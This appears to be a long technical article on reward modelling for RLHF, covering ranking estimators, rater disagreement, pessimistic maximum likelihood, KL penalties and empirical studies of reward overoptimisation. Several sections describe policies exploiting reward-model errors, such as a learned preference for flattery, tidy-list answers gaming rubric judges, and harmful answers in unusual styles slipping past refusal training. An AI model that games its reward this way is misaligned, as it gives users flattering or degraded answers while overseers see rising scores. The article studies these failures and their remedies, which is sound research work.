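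Earlier work on rankings also suggests that the K⁴ is an artefact. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) studies a learner that chooses which sets of items to show and gets answers that follow the PL model. If raters name only the winner, showing larger sets doesn't reduce the number of queries needed in the worst case. If they rank their top m items, learning is m times faster.

### How much splitting loses

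The loss, which the theorem doesn't quantify, can be calculated when all responses have equal rewards. Under the PL formula, a full ranking of K responses is then as informative as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − … − 1/K) independent comparisons of randomly chosen pairs from the same list. The split estimator extracts the equivalent of 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) such comparisons.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in independent comparisons, split | Worth in independent comparisons, full ranking |
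|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Most of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine are therefore redundant, but splitting loses little information. The split estimator needs about 6% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to match the full-ranking estimator. It never needs more than a third more, however long the rankings are. Unequal rewards do not necessarily change the loss by much. For example, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 and a single feature that takes the values 2, 1 and 0, the split estimator's variance is 5% larger than the full-ranking estimator's.

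By the same calculation, InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings were equivalent to between 120,000 and 360,000 independent comparisons, so 100,000 is a slightly conservative estimate of that dataset's size.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the estimators in a simulation. They drew the features and the true weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution and generated between 10 and 500 rankings, first with K = 4 and then with K = 9. Both estimators converged, but the full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater for K = 9, as the theory predicts. The simulation checks the mathematics in small samples, but it can't show whether people rank as the PL model describes, because the PL model produced the rankings.

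The theorems also don't explain why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted only when its developers shuffled the pairs. Shuffling changes the order in which training uses the terms of the loss, but not the loss or its minimum. Theorem 4.2 describes the minimum, so it applies equally with or without shuffling.

### Full rankings in language models

Zhu and Jiao, with other colleagues, later applied the full-ranking estimator to language models. Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained the reward model *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* from Llama2-7B-Chat and the larger *Starling-RM-34B* from Yi-34B-Chat. Both used Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. They warn that the reward models probably inherit GPT-4's preferences, including one for longer answers.

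On conversations that people had judged, the smaller Starling model gave the preferred response the higher score 76.2% of the time, and the larger model did so 80.7% of the time. These results show that training on full rankings works at this scale, but not whether it beats splitting, because the published results include no reward model trained on the same rankings split into pairs. Comparing the two Starling models doesn't settle the question, since they differ in size and in the language model they started from.

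A more recent reward model comes closer to the conditions of Theorem 4.1. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores each response against a rubric, uses the scores as features, and fits a linear PL reward to complete rankings by maximum likelihood. The released data contain 793 rankings for fitting this reward. The reward produces plausible orderings when compared with neural reward models, but the paper treats the behaviour of language models trained on it as the more important test.

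The evidence closest to a direct comparison comes from methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *LiPO* (2024) reports that ranked lists improve pairwise methods such as DPO, even though these methods treat all pairs from a list equally. A loss designed for whole lists improved the results further, but some other listwise losses were not effective. These results fit the theory only loosely, because the best loss was not the PL likelihood and the gain may not come from lower variance. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) offers a more general framework for fine-tuning on ranked choices by maximum likelihood, under any choice model that meets certain regularity conditions.

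*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that rankings carry more information than pairs but demand more of annotators. A ranking of nine items is worth collecting if it takes less effort than about eleven separate comparisons, assuming the rater stays attentive to the end of the list.

### When raters differ

Everything so far assumes that the same weights θ* underlie every ranking. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as varying across annotators, which raises the question of how much disagreement the models can accommodate.

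Some kinds of disagreement among raters are compatible with BTL. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive BTL from raters who are individually consistent. Each rater adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and always prefers the response with the higher total. The randomness comes from which rater judges the pair. If the difference between the biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, the pooled choices follow BTL exactly. If the biases are normally distributed, the choices follow the similar Thurstone model.

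BTL fails when some raters are more decisive than others. Suppose half the raters prefer A to B with odds of 9 to 1, and B to C with the same odds. If they follow BTL, they prefer A to C with odds of 81 to 1. The other half are indifferent and choose at random, which also satisfies BTL. In the pooled data, raters choose A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. These are odds of 7 to 3, so BTL requires odds of (7/3)² ≈ 5.4 for A over C. But raters actually choose A over C 74.4% of the time (the average of 98.8% and 50%), which is odds of about 2.9. No single reward fits all three pairs, even though each half of the raters fits BTL.

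The fitted reward then depends on which pairs people compared. If they compared only A with B and B with C, the MLE gives a reward gap of 0.85 for each pair and predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, which is ten points too high. If they compared all three pairs equally often, the two gaps shrink to 0.65, and the predictions become 66% for A over B and B over C, and 79% for A over C, each off by four or five points. More data would not reduce the errors in either case.

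Splitting rankings into pairs now also changes the estimated rewards. If both groups rank all three responses according to the PL model, the split estimator converges to a gap of 0.65 both between A and B and between B and C, while the full-ranking estimator converges to gaps of about 0.59 and 0.76. Under a single PL model, the two estimators would converge to the same gaps, so developers could take a large difference between them as a sign that the model is wrong.

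### How far real preferences depart from BTL

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested BTL on eight datasets, seven from games and sports and one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. The Arena data covered 129 models and about 1.5 million votes. They added variables to the BTL formula that should be useless if BTL is true, and checked whether the fit improved. It improved in all eight datasets, with a p-value of 0.001 for the Arena.

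With that many votes, however, even a small departure from BTL can be statistically significant. Tang and colleagues also measured how well different systems predicted the next vote. Elo, a chess rating system that gives each player one score and updates it after every game, had an average log loss of 0.6607 on the Arena. A system that tracked a separate win rate for every pair of models had a loss of 0.6619, and always giving each side a 50% chance would have produced 0.6931. Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success on most of the datasets to sparse data, which favour simple systems. That explanation is less convincing for the Arena, where each pair of models met about 180 times on average. It seems more likely that the departure from BTL was real but too small to matter for prediction.

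This evidence is indirect because the votes compared whole models, whereas a reward model scores single responses. Each comparison between two models pools votes from many prompts, and pooling prompts can break BTL just as pooling raters can. BTL could therefore hold for every pair of responses and still fail for models. It could also fail badly for responses on divisive topics with little effect on the averages.

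### Whether the order survives

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model can be useful without getting the probabilities right. It can pick the best of several responses as long as it ranks them in the correct order, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward has this property. Their analysis replaces BTL with a weaker assumption, that there is one true reward and raters are more likely to choose correctly when the gap in reward between two responses is larger.

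The example with the indifferent raters satisfies this assumption. The majority chooses correctly 70% of the time when the gap is small and 74.4% of the time when it is large. All the fitted rewards above put A first, B second and C third, even though they get the sizes of the gaps wrong.

Raters who disagree about the order itself are a harder case. Suppose 60% of raters always rank A above B above C, and 40% always rank B above C above A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but if all three pairs are compared equally often, the fitted reward puts B first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward fitted with the BTL loss to raters with hidden differences orders options by their Borda count, the average rate at which an option beats the alternatives. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%, while A's is 60%. Removing C from the comparisons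 would put A first. B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but that is a judgement about how to weigh people's preferences against each other, and training with this loss builds it in without the developer having chosen it.

Tang and colleagues warn that even when raters share one order, Elo can fail to recover a consistent ranking if some pairings are much more common than others. The correct order was also not enough for InstructGPT's training, because PPO maximised the average score minus a penalty, and that average depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

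InstructGPT's contractors seem to have agreed on much of how to rank responses. The reward models' accuracy was less than three points lower for contractors whose labels weren't in the training data than for those whose labels were. If the two groups had held opposing views on many prompts, the drop should have been larger. But both groups were hired for the same job, and the comparison can't reveal disagreements that divide both groups in the same proportions.

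## Why can an accurately estimated reward still produce a bad policy?

The guarantees so far bound a reward model's error on the pairs that people compared. Once training starts, however, the policy produces new responses, and its quality depends on their true reward. Zhu and colleagues measure this quality by the policy's suboptimality, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the policy obtained, averaged over prompts. They apply the measure to the greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward and ignores uncertainty in the estimate. Their Theorem 3.9 gives a case where the greedy policy's expected suboptimality stays above 0.1 at every sample size, even though the error on the compared pairs shrinks towards zero.

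### Four responses to one prompt

The case has a single prompt, four possible responses and three features. Zhu and colleagues don't say what the features represent. For illustration, suppose the first is 1 when a response flatters the user, and the second is 1 when it contains a worked example. The third is 0 for every response and is included only so that the weights can sum to zero. The true weights are θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so people dislike flattery and slightly like worked examples.

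| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate if the single comparison misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, flattery and an example | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂, flattery only | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| a₃, neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄, an example only | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The best response is a₄. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the worked example, so the estimate of θ₂ becomes more precise as n grows. Only the remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, provides information about flattery. The flattering response has a reward lower by 1, so under BTL a person still chooses it with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27.

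If that happens, flattery wins its only comparison in the data. As with 100 wins out of 100, only the limit on the length of θ keeps the estimate finite. The limit here is 2, so θ̂₁ is about 1.36, while the true value is −1. Both flattering responses then score 2.36 too high, and a₁ outscores a₄. The greedy policy picks a₁ and loses 0.1 − (−0.9) = 1.

Zhu and colleagues state the theorem for every n above 1, but their proof requires n above 500. They multiply the loss of 1 by 0.26, a lower bound on the chance that the comparison is misleading, and by 0.5, a lower bound on the chance that θ̂₂ is reasonable, so the expected loss is at least 0.13. In large samples θ̂₂ is almost always accurate, so the expected loss is close to 0.27.

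The misjudged pair is one of n, so it adds 2.36²/n to the mean squared error on the compared pairs. Random error in θ̂₂ adds about 4/n. With 10,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error is about 0.03. A developer who tested this reward model on new comparisons drawn in the same proportions would find almost nothing wrong with it.

### When greedy choice is safe

The theorem does not rule out that more data would help, because its example changes with n. The dataset contains exactly one comparison of a₂ with a₃, however large it is. If these comparisons were always 1% of the data, a dataset of 10,000 would include 100 of them, and the chance that people favoured flattery in most of those would be less than one in a million.

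A short derivation shows what the greedy policy needs. Write Δ for the average features of the best policy minus those of the greedy policy. The greedy policy maximises the estimated reward, so θ̂ · Δ cannot be positive, and

SubOpt = θ* · Δ ≤ (θ* − θ̂) · Δ ≤ ‖θ* − θ̂‖_Σ · ‖Δ‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

Lemma 3.1 bounds ‖θ* − θ̂‖_Σ, the error on the compared pairs. The norm ‖Δ‖_{Σ⁻¹} depends on how well the data measure the direction in which the two policies differ. In the example, Δ is (−1, 0, 0) when the comparison misleads, and this norm is √n, which cancels the error's 1/√n decline. If 1% of the comparisons tested flattery, the norm would be 10 at every n, and the bound would shrink along with the error.

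If developers draw comparisons from a fixed distribution that covers every direction in which responses can differ, the greedy policy approaches the best one at the rate √(d/n). For decisions with several steps, Zhu and colleagues similarly expect the greedy policy to do well without further precautions if Σ covers all directions well.

For a language model, the concern is directions that a dataset of a given size barely measures. Most comparisons involve responses typical of the supervised model. Unusual responses, such as those that switch language halfway or repeat one sentence, may appear in only a handful of pairs. If the reward model happens to score them highly, reinforcement learning can make them common. Theorem 3.9 describes this risk at any single sample size, but it does not imply that the same weakness would persist if developers kept enlarging one dataset in fixed proportions.

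### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues analyse a remedy that keeps the MLE but changes how the policy uses it. It starts from a confidence set of all weight vectors θ of length at most B that lie within a distance f of θ̂, measured in the norm of Σ + λI. Because f is the bound from Lemma 3.1, the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is narrow in directions that the data cover well and wide in the others.

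The algorithm then scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that any θ in the set gives it. If φ(π) is the average feature vector of the responses that policy π chooses, the score is

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ · (φ(π) − v) − f · ‖φ(π) − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

The algorithm scores each policy by its estimated reward minus a penalty for uncertainty, both measured relative to a reference vector v, and returns the policy with the highest score.

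In the example, we can set v to zero, which is also the feature vector of a₃, and make λ negligible. The penalty for a₄ is then f times √(n/(n − 1)), and the penalty for a₁ is f times √(n + n/(n − 1)). With 10,000 comparisons these multipliers are 1 and 100. Because f shrinks like 1/√n, the penalty for a₄ vanishes as n grows, while the penalty for a₁ settles at a constant far larger than any reward the assumptions allow. Pessimism therefore rules out a₁ whichever way the single comparison goes. (The paper prints the multiplier for a₄ without the square root, which makes no difference in the limit.)

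The penalty for a₄ is small even though a₄ appears in none of the comparisons. It differs from a₃ by (0, 1, 0), just as a₁ differs from a₂, and under a linear reward equal feature differences mean equal reward gaps. Comparing flattering responses with and without a worked example therefore also measures what an example adds to a plain response. The penalty for a₁ is a hundred times larger, although a₁ appears in all but one of the comparisons, because its reward gap to a₃ depends on flattery. Coverage in this theory depends on directions in feature space, so a response can be common in the data and still be poorly covered. All of this relies on the reward being linear. If people liked worked examples only as relief from flattery, the data would provide no information about a₄.

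Theorem 3.2 gives the general guarantee. For any λ > 0 and any v, with probability at least 1 − δ,

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) + λB² ) · ‖φ(π*) − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹},

where π̂ is the pessimistic policy and π* the best one. The last factor measures coverage. It involves only the best policy, whereas the bound for the greedy policy also involves whatever response the greedy policy happens to pick. Pessimism thus needs data that cover one good policy, and greedy choice needs data that cover every response with a chance of scoring highest. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the pessimistic policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. If the best responses lie in directions that the data hardly measure, it may miss them.

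The proof compares the pessimistic score with the true value. Write J(π) for the true expected reward of π minus the constant θ* · v. Then

SubOpt(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

- Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero, because π̂ has the highest pessimistic score.
- Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is at most zero if the confidence set contains θ*, because the minimum over the set cannot exceed the value at θ*.
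- J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) is the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy. Both θ* and the θ that gives the minimum lie within f of θ̂, so this amount is at most 2f · ‖φ(π*) − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}.

The same decomposition shows why greedy choice can fail. Greedy choice replaces Ĵ with the plain estimate, so the chosen policy's estimated value minus its true value no longer has to be negative. In the example, this difference is 1.46 − (−0.9) = 2.36. Choosing the maximum favours responses whose rewards are overestimated, and Lemma 3.1 does not limit the size of the overestimate in a direction that the data barely cover.

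### Choosing the reference vector

Subtracting v from every feature vector doesn't change how policies rank by estimated reward, but it can change their penalties a great deal. Zhu and colleagues show this with their earlier pair of responses, which have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them never measures θ₁. If v is zero, the penalty for (1, 1) therefore grows without limit as λ shrinks. If v is (1, 0), subtracting it from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), and the multiplier is at most 1.

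As a rule of thumb, they recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference v. This rule fails in their four-response example, where the most common response is a₂, which appears in every comparison. With v = φ(a₂), a₂ has no penalty, while a₄, which differs from a₂ in lacking flattery, gets a multiplier of 100 when n is 10,000. The pessimistic policy would then always pick a₂ or a₁ and lose at least 1. In large samples the greedy policy picks a₄ about 73% of the time, so pessimism with this reference is worse than no pessimism. Theorem 3.2 still holds, but its coverage factor grows like √n, so the bound never shrinks.

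The reference vector in effect determines which response counts as safe where the data are uninformative. A good choice is one for which the data give an accurate estimate of the gap to the best response, but developers don't know the best response in advance. For a language model, the usual baseline is the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT substitutes for pessimism, which is hard to compute exactly for a neural network.

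The guarantee is conservative even with v = 0. In this example, the reward bound LB is about 2.8, so 1/γ is about 288. With C set to 1 and the log term dropped, the score of a₄ becomes positive only after about 25 million comparisons. Until then, the pessimistic policy picks a₃ and loses 0.1. With a penalty of two ordinary standard errors, it would typically pick a₄ after about 1,600 comparisons.

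### How good can any method be?

Theorem 3.10 shows that the rate in Theorem 3.2 cannot be improved. Let Λ be the largest allowed value of the coverage factor ‖φ(π*)‖_{Σ⁻¹}. If d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², there are features for which every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage factor is at most Λ. The upper bound for pessimistic MLE depends on Λ, d and n in the same way, so the method is optimal up to a constant factor if the range of the reward is fixed.

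The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. Two of the responses are candidates for the best, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of each prompt's comparisons involve the candidate whose reward is uncertain. Each prompt therefore has 6n/(dΛ²) informative comparisons. The reward gap between the two candidates, estimated from these comparisons, has a sampling error of order Λ√(d/n). If the true gap is of that size, no algorithm can reliably tell which candidate is better.

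Zhu and colleagues also simulated the four-response example 100 times at each sample size, with n between 10 and 500. As n grew, the MLE's error on compared pairs fell and the pessimistic policy's suboptimality fell towards zero, but the greedy policy stayed poor. The simulation confirms the calculation, but the problem was designed to make the greedy policy fail, so the result does not show how often real data have this form.

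### Without linear structure

Linearity limits how a reward model can go wrong. If the model overrates one response, it must also overrate others that share the responsible features, and comparisons of those responses can expose the error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, drops the linearity assumption. Lukas, one of its authors, summarised the results on the forum LessWrong.

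The paper calls a distribution of training data safe if every reward model whose average error on it is at most ε, as a fraction of the reward's range, leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best one, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

Any distribution that gives every possible response some probability is safe if the average error ε is small enough, but the ε that guarantees safety is proportional to the probability of the least likely response. This bound is provably tight up to a factor of √2. For example, if there is a single prompt, the rarest response appears once in a million samples and the limit on regret is 0.1, the guarantee requires an average error below about 0.00000007.

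For a fixed ε, however, an average error below ε may not prevent a bad policy. Suppose a policy has a regret of at least L and uses only responses whose combined probability in the training data is below ε. A reward model can score those responses highest, be exactly right about all others, and still have an average error below ε. If at least 1/ε policies have a regret of at least L and no responses in common, no training distribution rules out this failure, because the data cannot give every policy's responses a large enough share. Lukas illustrates this with a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data will contain very few examples of some. A further theorem extends the negative result to RLHF with a KL penalty when the reference policy gives bad responses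 a low enough probability.

These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it, and Lukas notes that deep learning usually does better than the worst case. A network that has learned to penalise harmful content in a hundred styles may well penalise it in a new one. Theorem 3.9 covers a much narrower situation, but there the standard estimator itself produces the bad reward, with a probability of 27%.

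### How true reward can rise and then fall

In overoptimisation, responses usually improve before they get worse, but neither result describes this pattern. In the four-response example, a policy that initially chose each response with equal probability would get worse from the start if the comparison were misleading. A small change to the set-up produces the initial improvement and later decline.

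Suppose half of a policy's responses are ordinary, with a true reward of 0, and almost half are good, with a true reward of 1. One in 10,000 is faulty, with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the ordinary and good responses correctly but gives the faulty response a 3. We then use best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

| n | Chance of keeping a faulty response | Average score | Average true reward |
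|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.26 | −0.26 |

Mild selection mostly replaces ordinary responses with good ones, which the reward model scores correctly, but strong selection picks the rare faulty response that the model overrates. If people had compared 10,000 pairs of responses from this policy, only about two pairs would have included a faulty response, and the root-mean-square error over all the pairs would be about 0.06.

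Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this curve in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the true, or gold, reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy using best-of-n sampling or PPO, in most cases without a KL penalty.

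The gold reward rose and then fell with both methods. If d now stands for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the initial policy, the gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for PPO,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points. According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and PPO does so at about seven times.

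Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data was no better than training for one, but four times as much data helped substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

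### Does the decline come from poor coverage?

Zhu and colleagues cite these experiments as an empirical observation of the failure in Theorem 3.9. In both cases, training on a reward model that fits its comparisons produces a bad policy. But the failure in the theorem starts with a person's unlucky choice in a rare comparison. This could not happen with the synthetic labels, because the response with the higher gold score always won. The proxies were also smaller than the gold model, so some of them may have been unable to represent its scores however much data they had. Extra data helped, which fits an explanation based on coverage. Larger proxies also helped, which suggests that limited capacity contributed too, but the experiments do not separate the two causes.

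Gao and colleagues rule out one simple explanation for a decline in gold reward. If a proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold reward, though by less than the proxy score rises. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, for example, the expected gold reward rises by half as much. For it to fall, the errors must be concentrated among the responses that optimisation favours, or the noise must have a different distribution, as in the table above.

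*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with a proxy that exceeds the true reward by a constant. Every proxy score is wrong, but best-of-n sampling with this proxy can never cause a systematic decline in the true reward. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. An inaccurate reward model therefore does not by itself imply the rise-and-fall curve.

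Overoptimisation can also occur without a separately learned reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements serving as the gold reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when a language model graded responses against fixed written criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and had both the training judge and a stronger judge grade its answers on a separate benchmark every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

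No one estimated a reward from comparisons in that experiment, so the statistical theory of the MLE cannot explain the decline. Yang and colleagues attribute it to easy ways of satisfying generic criteria, such as opening every answer with a tidy list. The stronger judge is a language model and may be biased, but a constant bias could not make its score fall while the other judge's score rose.

### How much optimisation a dataset supports

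Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the position of the peak to the number of comparisons, M. Their theory has no shared features at all. Each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and only a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy can expect no more than average from the rest. Its gain over the reference policy therefore cannot exceed that of picking the best of about 2pM random draws. If K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the gain is at most

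σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

According to this bound, developers should let K grow roughly like log(pM). With a smaller K they give up improvement that the data could support, and with a larger one they risk overoptimisation. More data helps very slowly, since √(log M) grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

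The experiment is good evidence that extra comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence that there are no shared features. Under a fixed linear reward and good coverage, Theorem 3.2 suggests that the gain levels off, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√M. None of the four curves that Aouad and colleagues compared has this shape. They also used the gold reward to locate each peak, but developers who rely on human labels cannot observe that reward for every response.

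If poor coverage is the problem, fresh comparisons of the policy's current responses should help, because they measure the directions in which the policy has moved. The evidence for this is mixed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly retraining the reward model slowed overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested a reward model that predicts only a number. Updating it during training brought it back into line with the expert model it was meant to imitate, but the policy still overoptimised each updated version within 200 steps of reinforcement learning.

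## Does the KL penalty used in practice prevent that failure?

InstructGPT's developers used a plain MLE reward and a KL penalty, with no explicit pessimism. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless connect their theory to this practice, writing that pessimism "can be implemented via adding regularization in policy training steps", as in InstructGPT. They do not prove this. Pessimistic MLE penalizes a policy when the comparisons provide little information about its rewards, while a KL penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

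### The policy that a KL penalty selects

The effect of the penalty has an exact formula. For a single prompt and an estimated reward r̂, training maximises

J_β(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [ r̂(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Now define a policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward,

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r̂(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r̂(y) = β log( π_β(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

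J_β(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise, so π_β is the optimum. Any other policy π has an objective value lower by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

With a large β, the optimal policy stays close to the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the greedy policy, restricted to responses that the reference policy can produce. At β = 1, one extra point of estimated reward multiplies the odds of a response by 2.7. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it multiplies them by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

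Real training stops well short of such ratios. PPO reinforces the responses it samples, and InstructGPT's run sampled 256,000, so a kind of response that the reference policy gives once in a billion times would probably never have come up. The formula covers only the penalty's effect and leaves out any protection from stopping early.

### The penalty in the four-response example

In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, people dislike flattery, but in 27% of datasets the only comparison that tests it favors flattery. The estimated weights are then about (1.36, 0.10, −1.46), and the two flattering responses get the highest scores. The table shows the true reward of π_β in this case for two reference policies. One gives each response equal probability, and the other gives the flattering responses 1% each and the remaining two 49% each.

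| β | Uniform reference | Reference that rarely flatters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.45 | 0.03 |
| 10 | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| 1 | −0.74 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 | −0.93 |

Training on the misleading reward never helps here. The KL penalty only limits the damage, and how well it does so depends on the reference policy. If that policy rarely flatters, the damage is small at β = 1, but flattering responses become the majority once β falls below about 0.35.

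The penalty also lowers true reward in the other 73% of datasets, where the estimate points the right way. Averaged over all datasets, the greedy policy has a true reward of −0.17. With the uniform reference, the KL-penalised policy averages −0.30 at β = 1 and −0.43 at β = 10, because the penalty keeps it close to a policy that flatters half the time. With the reference that rarely flatters, it averages 0.03 at β = 1, which is much better than the greedy policy but no better than using the reference policy unchanged.

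More data of the same kind would not change this. Unlike the pessimistic penalty, the KL penalty does not depend on how well the comparisons measure each reward. With a uniform reference policy, the KL penalty is the same whichever of the four responses the policy shifts probability toward.

Zhu and colleagues' suggestion therefore holds only if the responses with poorly measured rewards are also the ones the reference policy rarely gives. This is plausible when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. Most of the responses compared for InstructGPT came from supervised models, so the condition probably held roughly there.

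### Feature directions and probability ratios

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines two notions of coverage that matter here. The first, data coverage, measures how far apart two candidate rewards can be on one response when the gap between them is small on average over the reference policy's responses. For a linear reward, this depends on how well those responses cover each direction in feature space. The coefficient D² is the worst case over all responses. With well-chosen data, it can be as low as order d, where d is the number of features.

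The second notion is the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over all policies and responses, which does not depend on features. For text, this ratio is enormous. If the reference policy assigns each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and the ratio for a policy that always produces it is about 10³⁰.

A KL penalty depends on the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy in the four-response example produces responses as often as they appear in 10,000 comparisons. It then gives each flattering response about half the time, the plain response once in 20,000, and the best response never. The comparisons measure the value of a worked example very well, so pessimistic MLE with a suitable reference vector eventually finds the best response. But the KL penalty is infinite for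 any policy that gives that response with positive probability. At β = 1, the trained policy has a true reward of about −0.95, whichever way the comparison on flattery went.

Language models assign almost every text some probability, so the KL penalty is finite in practice. At β = 0.02, a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ receives a penalty of about 1.4 points of reward. But most ordinary 100-token responses are about that improbable, so a large penalty does not show that a response is strange or that its reward is uncertain.

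### The case for a stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation. They cite Zhu and colleagues among the evidence that it is provably suboptimal, although Theorem 3.9 concerns a greedy policy with no penalty at all. Their own argument fills this gap. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and measure how well such data cover a policy π by

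C(π) = E_π[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

the average probability ratio over the responses that π gives. This equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence between π and π_ref.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why this is the relevant quantity. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward on the reference policy's responses. The average error on the responses of π is then at most e · √C(π). (Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, but it cancels when we compare policies.) Since e · √C is never more than βC + e²/(4β), we have

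true reward of π ≥ estimated reward of π − β · C(π) − e²/(4β).

Maximising the estimated reward minus β · C(π) therefore maximises a lower bound on the true reward, up to a constant. This is a form of pessimism that needs no confidence set.

The KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a policy keeps only a fraction q of the reference policy's responses. Then C, which determines the risk, is 1/q, but the KL divergence is only the logarithm of that, log(1/q). With q = 1/22,000, the KL divergence is only 10, while the average reward error could be nearly 150 times the error on the reference policy's responses.

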